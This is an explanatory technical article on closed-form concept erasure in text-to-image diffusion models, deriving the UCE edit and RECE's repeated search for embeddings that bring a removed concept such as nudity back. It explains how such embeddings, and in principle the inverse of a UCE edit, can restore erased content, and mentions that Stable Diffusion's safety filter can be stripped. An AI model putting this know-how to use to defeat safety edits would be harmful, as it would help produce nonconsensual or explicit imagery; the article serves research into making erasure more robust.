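# Repeated closed-form erasure of embeddings that bring back a removed concept in text-to-image models

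## How can a formula remove a concept from an image generator?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a class of object. Developers want to erase concepts because text-to-image models learn from huge collections of pictures scraped off the web, which include pornography and the work of painters who never agreed to be imitated. Most erasure methods retrain part of the model until it stops producing the concept. A smaller family skips training and computes the new weights directly from a formula, which researchers call a closed-form edit. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known closed-form method for image models, Unified Concept Editing (UCE).

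A single UCE edit usually leaves some inputs that still produce the concept. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore repeat the edit in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, RECE, uses a second formula to find an input that brings the concept back, removes that input with another UCE edit, and then repeats both steps. The similarly named RACE is a different method that uses gradient training. RECE is built on the UCE edit, which changes one small part of the generator.

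### From a prompt to a picture

Gong and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released image generator from 2022. It has three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, an autoencoder that converts between full-size images and a much smaller compressed version called the latent, and a denoising network (the U-Net) that generates the image entirely in latent form. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed to run diffusion models on raw pixels, where training often took hundreds of GPU days.

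Image generation starts from random noise. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampler subtracts part of it. After 50 steps at the default settings, the autoencoder's decoder turns the result into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. In a method called classifier-free guidance, the U-Net makes two predictions per step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler amplifies the difference between them so that the picture follows the user's prompt more closely. UCE, covered later, maps nudity to this empty prompt.

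The text encoder splits the prompt into at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector, called a text embedding, for each. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each embedding has 768 entries. The U-Net receives no other information about the prompt. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embedding for "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" also contains some information about the color.

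Text meets picture in the cross-attention layers, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16. Each layer holds a key matrix $W_k$ and a value matrix $W_v$, and multiplies every text embedding $c$ by both:

$$k = W_k c, \qquad v = W_v c.$$

Meanwhile the layer computes a query for each location in the latent image. Stacking queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer's output is

$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V,$$

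where $m$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between a location's query and each token's key into a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights at one location add up to 1. So the key settles where in the picture a token has influence, and the value settles what it contributes there.

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) points out that $W_k$ and $W_v$ are convenient to edit because the keys and values they produce depend only on the text, not on the image or the denoising step. An edit to these matrices therefore acts the same way throughout generation. The 32 matrices, two in each of the 16 layers, make up about 2.2 percent of the U-Net's parameters.

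### Why edit the weights at all

Stable Diffusion comes with a safety filter, a separate checker that inspects each finished picture and returns a black image when it detects something unsafe. Such filters work well enough when users can reach a model only through a company's own interface, but they are close to useless once the model's files are public. In the developers' own release, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the checker is in its own folder next to the text encoder and the U-Net, and anyone who downloads the model can run the rest without it. According to the title of a 2022 tutorial cited by Gandikota and colleagues, the filter can be removed in five seconds.

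Run-time guidance has the same weakness. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) steers denoising away from unsafe content, but a user with the source code can delete the lines that do the steering. Retraining on a cleaned dataset changes the model's weights, but *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says this takes over 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion. It adds that version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produces explicit images and draws ordinary scenes worse than its predecessors.

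Editing the trained weights avoids most of this and adds no separate part that could be deleted. The edit protects only the copies that carry it, and the original 1.4 weights are in circulation. Erasure is therefore mainly useful to a developer who edits a model before releasing it, which is also the use Lu and colleagues have in mind.

Fine-tuning can remove a concept, and Kim and Qi (2025) list more than a dozen methods that use it in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They object that gradient training is slow, needs careful tuning and can damage the model's other abilities. On one consumer graphics card, Gong and colleagues timed a closed-form UCE edit at 1.2 seconds and two popular fine-tuning methods at 23 and 62 minutes.

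### The UCE objective

Write $W^{\text{old}}$ for any one of the 32 key and value matrices before the edit, and $W$ for its replacement. The person doing the edit supplies a set $E$ of concepts to erase, a destination concept for each, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. All of these enter as text embeddings: $c_i$ for an erased concept, $c_i^*$ for its destination, $c_j$ for a preserved one. In the form that Gong and colleagues use, UCE picks the $W$ that minimises a sum of three terms,

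$$D_{\text{erase}}+\lambda_1 D_{\text{keep}}+\lambda_2 D_{\text{change}},$$

where

$$D_{\text{erase}}=\sum_{E}\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2,\qquad D_{\text{keep}}=\sum_{P}\|(W-W^{\text{old}})c_j\|^2,\qquad D_{\text{change}}=\|W-W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2.$$

The erasing term measures the difference between the new matrix's output for the erased concept and the old matrix's output for the destination. If it reaches zero, the rest of the U-Net receives the destination's keys and values whenever the input is the erased embedding. Gandikota and colleagues map an artist's name to a generic concept such as "art", and "nudity" to the empty prompt. When a concept has several tokens, they align its last token with the destination's last token.

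The middle term penalizes any difference between the new and old matrices' outputs for each preserved concept. When Gandikota and colleagues erased artists from a model, they filled $P$ with hundreds of other artists' names. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much preserving those names matters relative to the erasure.

The last term is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries, so it penalises any departure from the original, whatever concept it affects. This protects concepts that are not on the list. The term also guarantees that the formula below has a solution. Gong and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1.

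The objective in the original UCE paper has neither weight. The paper adds one extra preserved vector along each axis of the embedding space to keep the problem solvable. Summing the preservation error over all the axes gives exactly $\|W-W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2$, so the weighted version differs only in having adjustable weights. The weighted version is now the usual one, and *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) also starts from it.

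### Solving it

This is a least-squares problem, close kin to ridge regression in statistics, and it yields to the same treatment. The objective is a convex function of $W$, so wherever its gradient is zero it has its global minimum. The gradient is

$$2\sum_{E}(Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*)c_i^{\top}+2\lambda_1\sum_{P}(W-W^{\text{old}})c_jc_j^{\top}+2\lambda_2(W-W^{\text{old}}).$$

Setting it to zero, dividing by two and moving everything with $W^{\text{old}}$ to the right gives $WA=W^{\text{old}}B$, with

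$$A=\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda_2 I,\qquad B=\sum_{E}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda_2 I.$$

The matrix $A$ always has an inverse when $\lambda_2$ is positive. A product of the form $cc^{\top}$ has no negative eigenvalues, and adding $\lambda_2 I$ lifts every eigenvalue to at least $\lambda_2$. Hence

$$W=W^{\text{old}}BA^{-1}.$$

The edit takes only one inversion of a 768 by 768 matrix and some multiplication. In practice $\lambda_2$ cannot be arbitrarily small. Orgad and colleagues found that their version of the formula became numerically unstable when the corresponding weight fell below 0.01.

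One more line of algebra makes the result much easier to read. $A$ and $B$ differ only in their leading sums, so $B=A+\sum_E(c_i^*-c_i)c_i^{\top}$. For a single erased concept $c$ with destination $c^*$, this turns the solution into

$$W=W^{\text{old}}\left(I+(c^*-c)\,u^{\top}\right),\qquad u=A^{-1}c.$$

The new matrix is the old one times the identity plus a rank-one matrix, that is, the product of one column and one row. (With several erased concepts the added matrix has at most that many ranks.) Applied to any embedding $x$, the edited layer returns

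$$Wx=W^{\text{old}}\left(x+(u\cdot x)(c^*-c)\right).$$

So the edit shifts every input $x$ along one fixed direction, from the erased concept towards the destination, by an amount that depends on the overlap between $x$ and $u$. With nothing on the preserve list, $u$ is $c$ divided by $\lambda_2+\|c\|^2$, and the erased embedding moves a fraction $\|c\|^2/(\lambda_2+\|c\|^2)$ of the way to the destination. For $\lambda_2=0.1$ and $\|c\|^2=100$, this fraction is 99.9 percent.

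A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the preserve list. With $c=(3,0)$, $c^*=(0,3)$, $\lambda_2=1$ and no preserved concepts, $u=(0.3,0)$ and the erased embedding moves to $(0.3,2.7)$, nine tenths of the way to $c^*$. A bystander at $p=(2,2)$, which points partly in the same direction as $c$, also moves, to $(0.2,3.8)$. Adding $p$ to the preserve list with $\lambda_1=1$ changes $u$ to roughly $(0.28,-0.22)$. The bystander then moves only to $(1.67,2.33)$, but the erased embedding stops at $(0.5,2.5)$, five sixths of the way to $c^*$. In 768 dimensions, it is much easier to protect bystanders without weakening the erasure, at least until the lists grow long.

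$A$ and $u$ don't depend on $W^{\text{old}}$, only on the embeddings and the two weights, which are the same for every layer. All 32 matrices therefore get multiplied by the same factor, $I+(c^*-c)u^{\top}$. Since the text reaches the U-Net only through these matrices, editing them is equivalent to inserting one 768 by 768 matrix between the text encoder and the original U-Net. Given embeddings $x$, the edited model generates what the original model would have generated from the shifted embeddings. UCE therefore leaves whatever the U-Net learned about how naked bodies look in place and changes which inputs lead to it.

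### Earlier edits of the same kind

The formula has a short pedigree. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed a method called MEMIT for changing facts in language models, for instance making the model complete a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "baseball". They treat a weight matrix as an associative memory that maps input vectors (keys, in a different sense from the attention keys above) to stored outputs, and ask for the smallest-error matrix that stores the new pairs along with the old ones. Their update is

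$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\left(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the inputs to change, $R$ is the gap between the desired and the current outputs, and $C_0$ summarises the inputs whose outputs should stay put. Put $c$ for $K_1$, $W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$ for $R$ and $\lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda_2I$ for $C_0$, and out comes the UCE edit. The difference lies in where $C_0$ comes from. Pretraining data for a language model is out of reach, so Meng and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of inputs, while UCE lets the editor name the concepts that matter.

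Orgad and colleagues brought the idea to image generators with TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), which changes a model's default assumptions. Given "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", TIME makes the first prompt produce the keys and values of the second, so the model draws blue roses even when the prompt doesn't specify a colour. Its objective is UCE's with an empty preserve list, so it limits changes to all concepts equally. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits at once, only 47 percent of the pictures for neighbouring prompts that should have stayed the same did so. Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit to the gender of doctors that also affects teachers. They added the preserve list to prevent such side effects.

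The UCE edit carries over from Stable Diffusion to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, so *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it among its baselines.

### How researchers measure erasure

Erasure research relies on a handful of automatic scores, and most are less comparable between papers than they look.

- I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a set of 4,703 prompts taken from real users' images, covering violence, self-harm, sexual content and the like. Many never name the thing they produce.
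- NudeNet counts are the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, finds in the resulting pictures. Gong and colleagues count eight categories, including feet, bellies and armpits; Schramowski counted only exposed genitalia.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and lower means more alike. The reference set may be real photographs or the unedited model's own output, which gives very different numbers. Even against photographs, unedited Stable Diffusion scored 12.67 for Orgad and colleagues and 14.49 for Gandikota and colleagues.
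- CLIP score rates how well a picture matches its caption, using a separate model trained on image and text pairs. Higher is better, though the ceiling is odd: in Gandikota and colleagues' test, real photographs scored 30.41 and Stable Diffusion 31.32.
- LPIPS is a perceptual distance between two individual pictures, usually from the same prompt and random seed before and after the edit. It should be high for the erased concept and low for everything else.
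- Attack success rate is the share of attempts to bring back an erased concept that succeed. For nudity, Gong and colleagues use 143 I2P prompts and count a success when NudeNet detects nudity at a threshold of 0.45, looser than the 0.6 in their body-part counts.

Researchers normally compute FID and CLIP score on images generated from 30,000 captions of everyday scenes in COCO, a public dataset, so both scores measure damage to ordinary use but not whether the concept is gone.

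### What one edit leaves behind

UCE works on the simplest test. When Gong and colleagues typed "nudity" into a model edited with UCE, it generated landscapes and other unrelated pictures. This is roughly what the objective should produce, because the word's embedding now gives nearly the same keys and values as the empty prompt and so has little influence on the image.

But the objective constrains only the embeddings on its lists. A prompt can describe an undressed person without using the word, and if its embeddings overlap little with $u$, the edit hardly affects them. The text encoder adds to the problem by spreading a word's meaning into the embeddings around it. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, an unedited model still drew a puppy.

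UCE-edited models still produce nudity from I2P prompts. Gong and colleagues then computed an embedding from the edited weights. When they used this embedding in place of a prompt, the model generated naked people again, even though it had generated landscapes for the prompt "nudity".

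## How does the method find an embedding that brings the concept back?

In the original model, every cross-attention layer maps the embedding $c$ of "nudity" to keys and values, which the rest of the U-Net turns into a naked figure. After the UCE edit, $c$ no longer produces those keys and values, but Gong and colleagues reason that some other vector $c'$ may still do so. If the edited matrices map $c'$ to the keys and values that the original matrices produced from $c$, the edited model should generate the same image from $c'$ as the original did from $c$. They call such a vector a derived embedding.

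### The search problem and its solution

Number the 32 key and value matrices with an index $i$, and write $W_i^{\text{old}}$ and $W_i^{\text{new}}$ for each matrix before and after the edit. The search minimises the total mismatch over all of them:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\|W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\|^2.$$

In the UCE edit the embeddings were fixed and the weights were the unknown. Here the weights are fixed and the unknown is a single vector of 768 numbers, so this is an easier least-squares problem than the edit itself. The gradient with respect to $c'$ is zero when

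$$\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}\left(W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\right)=0,$$

and collecting the terms in $c'$ on one side gives the formula in the paper:

$$c'=\left(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\right)^{-1}\left(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\right)c.$$

Both sums are 768 by 768 matrices, however many rows the individual layers have. The search therefore needs one matrix inversion and no images.

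The objective has a unique minimum when the inverse in the formula exists, which requires that no nonzero embedding is mapped to zero by all 32 edited matrices (the matrices stacked on top of one another must have full column rank). Gong and colleagues infer uniqueness from convexity, but a convex function can have many equally good minima. The rank condition is plausible because the stack has far more rows than columns. Novello and Tonello count 19 million key and value parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture as 1.4. With 768 columns, that comes to about 25,000 rows, and an embedding that violated the condition would have to be orthogonal to all of them.

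This formula produced the embedding that made the UCE-edited model draw naked people again. Gong and colleagues got the same result when they used a length penalty to keep $c'$ short. They show sample pictures but don't report a success rate, so this is thin evidence on its own, but we would expect the result from the algebra of the two formulas.

### The exact answer

About 25,000 equations in 768 unknowns normally have no exact solution, and least squares settles for the best compromise. The UCE edit is a special case, because it multiplies all 32 matrices by the same factor. Call this factor $M$, so that

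$$W_i^{\text{new}}=W_i^{\text{old}}M,\qquad M=I+(c^*-c)u^{\top}.$$

Let $G=\sum_i W_i^{\text{old}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}$, and suppose that $M$ and $G$ both have inverses. Substituting into the formula for $c'$ gives

$$c'=(M^{\top}GM)^{-1}M^{\top}Gc=M^{-1}G^{-1}(M^{\top})^{-1}M^{\top}Gc=M^{-1}c.$$

The layer-specific terms cancel, so $W_i^{\text{new}}M^{-1}c=W_i^{\text{old}}c$ and the mismatch is exactly zero in each of the 32 matrices. Gong and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their published formulas.

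For a single erased concept, the inverse can be worked out by hand. Let

$$C_0=\lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda_2I,\qquad s=c^{\top}C_0^{-1}c,\qquad t=c^{\top}C_0^{-1}c^*.$$

$C_0$ is the part of the edit that preserves other concepts. The number $s$ measures the erased concept's overlap with itself, and $t$ measures its overlap with the destination. Both overlaps use $C_0^{-1}$, which gives less weight to the directions that the preserve list protects. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting a matrix after adding a rank-one term, shows that the vector $u$ from the UCE solution equals $C_0^{-1}c/(1+s)$. So $u\cdot c=s/(1+s)$ and $u\cdot c^*=t/(1+s)$.

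The edit moves every input $x$ to $x+(u\cdot x)(c^*-c)$. For $c'$ to arrive at $c$, it must satisfy

$$c'=c+\alpha(c-c^*),\qquad \alpha=u\cdot c'.$$

Taking the product of $u$ with both sides of the first equation gives $\alpha=u\cdot c+\alpha(u\cdot c-u\cdot c^*)$. Solving for $\alpha$ yields $s/(1+t)$, and so

$$c'=c+\frac{s}{1+t}\,(c-c^*).$$

The edit moves every embedding in one fixed direction, so any embedding that ends up at $c$ must have started on the straight line through $c$ and $c^*$. The formula gives this starting point unless $t=-1$. For every other value of $t$, an embedding exists that reproduces the old keys and values exactly.

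When an edit erases several concepts at once, the relation $c'=M^{-1}c$ still holds for each of them, with $M$ equal to the full product $BA^{-1}$ from the UCE solution. The short formula in $s$ and $t$ applies only when the edit erases a single concept.

Gong and colleagues' formula needs both the original and the edited matrices, but $M^{-1}$ depends only on the embeddings and on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Someone who has only the edited model could therefore undo a UCE edit if they know or guess the destination, the preserve list and the two weights. This would matter to a developer who released only the edited model, but it hardly matters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights are public.

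### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have two entries, and a layer's original matrix is the identity, so that it returns its input unchanged. Let the concept be $c=(1,0)$ and the destination $c^*=(0,1)$, with nothing on the preserve list and $\lambda_2=0.1$. Then $C_0=0.1I$, which gives $s=1/0.1=10$ and $t=0$. The formula returns

$$c'=(1,0)+10\,\big((1,0)-(0,1)\big)=(11,-10).$$

To check this, compute the edit. Here $u=c/(\lambda_2+\|c\|^2)=(1/1.1,\,0)=(10/11,\,0)$, so

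$$M=I+(c^*-c)u^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1/11&0\\10/11&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original concept $(1,0)$ now gives $(1/11,\,10/11)$, which is ten elevenths of the way to the destination. The derived embedding gives $(11/11,\;110/11-10)=(1,0)$, which is what the unedited layer returned for the concept.

The edit shrinks the concept's own coordinate by a factor of 11, and the first entry of $c'$, 11, restores it to full strength. After the edit, that entry also adds 10 units to the destination's coordinate, which the second entry, $-10$, cancels. The derived embedding therefore brings the concept back by amplifying the one eleventh of it that the erasure left behind.

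A nearly complete erasure can therefore require a very long $c'$. In this example it is almost 15 times as long as $c$. Its length depends heavily on the destination. With $\|c\|^2=\|c^*\|^2=100$, $\lambda_2=0.1$ and no preserve list, $s=1000$. If the concept and the destination are at right angles, then $t=0$, the multiplier is 1000, and $c'$ is about 14,000 long, compared with 10 for $c$. If instead $c\cdot c^*=50$, then $t=500$, the multiplier falls to about 2, and $c'$ is roughly $3c-2c^*$, with a length of about 26. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from Stable Diffusion, but they show why the length of $c'$ can become a problem when the next edit has to remove it.

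### When no such embedding exists

The exceptional case $t=-1$ is easiest to see in the earlier two-dimensional example with a bystander, where $c=(3,0)$, $c^*=(0,3)$, $\lambda_2=1$ and the preserved concept is $p=(2,2)$. With no weight on the preserve list, $c'=(30,-27)$. With $\lambda_1=1$, it is $(-2,5)$, much shorter and on the other side of $c$. The sign of $1+t$ has flipped, so somewhere between these two settings $1+t$ passes through zero. This happens at $\lambda_1=1/28$, where the edit becomes

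$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1/9&1/9\\8/9&8/9\end{pmatrix}.$$

For every input, the second entry of the output is eight times the first, so all outputs lie on one line. The old output, $(3,0)$, is not on that line, so no embedding can reproduce it. The search formula also fails, because the matrix it has to invert is singular.

An editor would hit this value only by coincidence. Without a preserve list, $c\cdot c^*$ would have to equal exactly $-\lambda_2$, which is $-0.1$ at Gong and colleagues' setting. Very close to that value, an exact $c'$ still exists but is extremely large.

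Other closed-form methods can produce a singular edit by design. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, forbid any change at all to the outputs for preserved concepts, where UCE only penalises such changes. Their update for one concept has the same shape as UCE's,

$$W=W^{\text{old}}\left(I+(c^*-c)v^{\top}\right),$$

but $v$ is the part of $c$ that lies outside the span of the preserved embeddings, divided by its own squared length. Because $v\cdot c=1$, the erased embedding goes all the way to the destination and leaves no remainder to amplify. If the destination also lies within the preserved span, then $v\cdot c^*=0$ and the edit leaves $c^*$ where it is. Now $c$ and $c^*$ give identical outputs, and no input gives the old output for $c$. UCE with a positive $\lambda_2$ avoids this collapse except at $t=-1$.

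The argument also works only if every layer shares the same factor. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each layer's key and value matrices on the output side by a matrix computed for that layer alone. For nudity, this matrix is a projection, which deletes some directions and so has no inverse. In general, then, no single $c'$ can undo the edit exactly, but an approximate match might still be good enough to produce a naked figure.

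### What the search leaves out

The search compares only the outputs of linear matrices. It ignores the softmax that turns keys into attention weights, the U-Net's 50 denoising steps, and the finished image. These omissions matter little when the match is exact. *TRACE* (2025) contains a theorem about the opposite operation, erasure. If the edited matrices give exactly the same outputs for a concept's word as the original matrices gave for a neutral word, the edited model produces the same distribution of images as the original did with the neutral word in the prompt. The proof works through each layer and denoising step, showing that identical keys and values give identical attention outputs, which give an identical latent for the next step.

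The same reasoning works in reverse, but matching one embedding does not determine the image, because the U-Net receives a prompt as 77 embeddings and the softmax weighs each token's key against the others. If we multiply all 77 by $M^{-1}$, do the same for the empty prompt used for guidance, and start from the same noise, the edited model repeats the original's computation and generates the same image, apart from rounding errors. The edited model can therefore still generate every image the original could.

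RECE finds approximate matches because it adds a penalty on the length of $c'$. The objective counts a squared error of a given size equally in every layer, but that error may affect the picture much more in one layer than in another. The softmax is exponential, so a modest error in a key can shift attention a lot, while a bigger error in a layer that contributes little to drawing bodies may be harmless.

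Moon and colleagues raise a related objection to closed-form methods that work from text embeddings. For a fixed prompt the keys and values never change, but the attention output also depends on the image-side queries, which vary with the latent, the denoising step and the layer. To test whether this matters, they took six short phrasings of a concept and trained the same simple classifier on either their text embeddings or the attention outputs recorded during denoising. On new prompts that expressed the concept in more varied language, the classifier trained on attention outputs recognised about five times as many as the one trained on text embeddings. The test covered artistic styles, fictional characters and celebrities, but not nudity, and it measured how well a classifier recognises prompts, not whether the concept reappears in images. Still, it suggests that the embeddings of a few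 phrases capture a concept narrowly, and RECE's search starts from an embedding of this kind.

That starting point is also biased toward female bodies. Gong and colleagues had the original model draw 60 pictures for "nudity", three for each of 20 random seeds, and the nudity detector found 89 female body parts in them and one male. They acknowledge that $c'$ inherits this imbalance, since it is built to make the edited model respond as the original did to $c$. The search can recover what the word "nudity" meant to the original model, but it doesn't cover other ways of producing a naked body.

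The search also doesn't require that any prompt produce $c'$. The text encoder turns a finite set of possible prompts into embeddings, while $c'$ is whatever vector solves the equations, possibly one far longer than any the encoder outputs. Someone running an open model can insert $c'$ directly, but someone typing prompts into a company's website can't. Gong and colleagues conclude from the naked figures in their test that UCE's erasure is incomplete. This is true of the weights, because the U-Net can still draw what it drew before. But the figures are weak evidence about prompts, because an exact $c'$ exists after practically any UCE edit, however few prompts still bring the concept back. Measuring that requires real prompts, such as those in I2P.

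Gradient searches take the softmax and the denoiser into account. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which adds noise to a latent image of the concept, has the edited model predict that noise from a candidate embedding, and adjusts the embedding by gradient descent to improve the prediction. Each step requires running the denoiser and differentiating through it, and methods that save time by using fewer noise samples find worse embeddings. In Yin and colleagues' test on a model with nudity partly erased, images from a search with 100 samples scored 26.16 for similarity to the concept, compared with 22.64 for a search with one sample. Their improved method takes four minutes to erase a concept, while Gong and colleagues timed all of RECE, searches and edits together, at 3.4 seconds.

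RECE's alternation of search and edit doesn't depend on the formula, though. PARSE, described in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), finds its embeddings by textual inversion, which uses gradient descent to learn a new word vector that reproduces the concept. Replacing textual inversion with two other gradient-based attacks gave broadly similar results.

Gradient descent may also fail to find an embedding that exists. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) reports attacks on AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that changes only the text encoder. Because the U-Net is unchanged, an embedding that makes it draw the concept is "guaranteed to exist", yet the attacks did not necessarily succeed more often than attacks on methods that change the U-Net. UCE also leaves the image generator intact, but the inverse of its edit can be written down, so the closed-form search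 directly computes an embedding that gradient descent might miss.

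## How is each embedding removed without wrecking the model?

Once the search has produced $c'$, RECE erases it by running the UCE edit again with $c'$ in place of $c$. When Gong and colleagues did this with the unmodified embedding, the model generated poor images of unrelated things. They attributed this to the embedding's length and added a penalty that keeps it short. The penalty helps in their experiments, but their theoretical argument for it proves much less than they need, partly because of a detail that their notation leaves unclear.

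### Which weights the edit starts from

In every round, Gong and colleagues reuse the UCE solution without changing its symbols, in the form $W=W^{\text{old}}BA^{-1}$. In their algorithm, $W^{\text{old}}$ means the matrices of the original, unedited model, so each round, read literally, would discard the earlier edits. In the appendix, however, they write the new weights as the previous round's weights times a factor.

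The two readings give very different models. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the original matrix is the identity, $c=(1,0)$, $c^*=(0,1)$, $\lambda_2=0.1$ and the search returns $c'=(11,-10)$. The UCE edit cuts the concept's share of the output for $c$ to one eleventh. If the next edit erased $c'$ from the original matrix, the output for $c$ would be $(0.45,0.55)$, and nearly half the concept would be back. The appendix version must be the intended one, and it also fits the prose, where Gong and colleagues remove $c'$ "from UCE's model". An implementation therefore has to keep the original matrices for the search to compare against and the latest ones for the edit to change.

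### What erasing the raw embedding does

Write $W_1$ for the weights after the UCE edit and $W_2$ for the weights after erasing $c'$ as well. With an empty preserve list,

$$W_2=W_1\left(I+(c^*-c')\,u'^{\top}\right),\qquad u'=\frac{c'}{\lambda_2+\|c'\|^2}.$$

The embedding $(11,-10)$ is far longer than $c$ and points away from the destination, so the edit has to move it a long way, which also moves everything that overlaps with $c'$. The factor in brackets even moves the destination from $(0,1)$ to $(0.50,0.50)$.

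But $W_1$ then multiplies the result, and $W_1$ already suppresses the concept. The final output for $(0,1)$ is $(0.05,0.95)$, hardly different from before. Since $W_1c'=W^{\text{old}}c$, the change in the weights is

$$W_2-W_1=(W_1c^*-W^{\text{old}}c)\,u'^{\top}.$$

The first factor doesn't depend on the length of $c'$, and the second shrinks roughly as $1/\|c'\|$. Length alone would therefore make the edit smaller, because changing the output by a fixed amount takes a smaller change to the matrix when the input is longer. In this example, the UCE edit changes the matrix by 1.29, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to its entries, and erasing the raw $c'$ changes it by another 0.10.

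A more likely cause is that the target drifts. When $c^*$ overlaps with $c$, the UCE edit also shifts the output for $c^*$, which the next edit uses as its target. Suppose that $c$ and $c^*$ both have length 10, that $c\cdot c^*=90$, and that the original matrix preserves lengths. The UCE edit then pushes the output for $c^*$ away from the concept's output by another 90 percent of the original distance between them. Here $c'$ is only a fifth longer than $c$, yet erasing it changes the weights about 1.6 times as much as the UCE edit did. Gong and colleagues don't report the lengths or overlaps of their embeddings, so this is only a possible explanation.

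### The search penalty

Gong and colleagues add the squared length of the embedding to the search objective, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\|W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\|^2+\lambda\|c'\|^2.$$

This adds $2\lambda c'$ to the gradient of the unpenalised search, and setting the new gradient to zero gives

$$c'=\left(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\right)^{-1}\left(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\right)c.$$

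The only difference from the unpenalised formula is the $\lambda I$ in the inverse. It does for the search what $\lambda_2I$ does for the edit. For any positive $\lambda$ the inverse exists, so the search always has exactly one answer, even in the rare cases where no embedding reproduces the old output. (In an intermediate line of the appendix $\lambda I$ sits inside the sum over the matrices, which would count it 32 times. The final formula has it once.)

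The penalty shortens some parts of $c'$ more than others. Let $H=\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}$. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$, the penalty multiplies the raw embedding's component by $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$. The component stays nearly unchanged if the edited matrices respond strongly to that direction and shrinks towards zero if they barely respond. The raw embedding amplifies a small remainder, so it tends to lie in a direction where the response is weak.

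In the example, $H$ has eigenvalues 1.83 and 0.0045, and $(11,-10)$ lies almost entirely along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty shrinks this vector to about 4 percent of its length, giving $c'\approx(0.50,-0.41)$. The edited matrix maps $c'$ to $(0.045,0.041)$, which recovers under 5 percent of the original output along $c$. The penalty evidently weakens the search less in Stable Diffusion, whose edited version still drew naked figures from a penalised embedding. There $H$ sums over 32 matrices, so the same $\lambda$ may be much smaller relative to it.

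### Theorem 1

To justify the penalty, Gong and colleagues consider how far an edit moves the output for an unrelated concept's embedding $d$, $\|W_2d-W_1d\|^2$. According to their Theorem 1, this quantity is zero, its minimum, when $c'=0$. They conclude that an embedding closer to zero does less harm.

The proof builds an upper bound in steps. The change in the output is at most $\|W_2-W_1\|_F^2\,\|d\|^2$. Taking out a further factor of $\|W_1\|_F^2$ leaves the squared distance between the edit's factor and the identity matrix, call it $F$. For a single erased embedding they then show

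$$F\le\|(c^*-c')c'^{\top}\|_F^2\;\|U^{-1}\|_F^2,\qquad U=c'c'^{\top}+\sum_P c_jc_j^{\top}.$$

Finally, they consider "only the first term" of this product. That term vanishes at $c'=0$ and at $c'=c^*$. They choose $c'=0$ as the target because someone who has only the edited weights may not know the destination.

The theorem is true, but for a trivial reason. With $c'=0$, the erasing term of the UCE objective is $\|W\cdot 0-W_1c^*\|^2$, which no choice of $W$ can change, so the best solution leaves the weights, and therefore unrelated concepts, unchanged.

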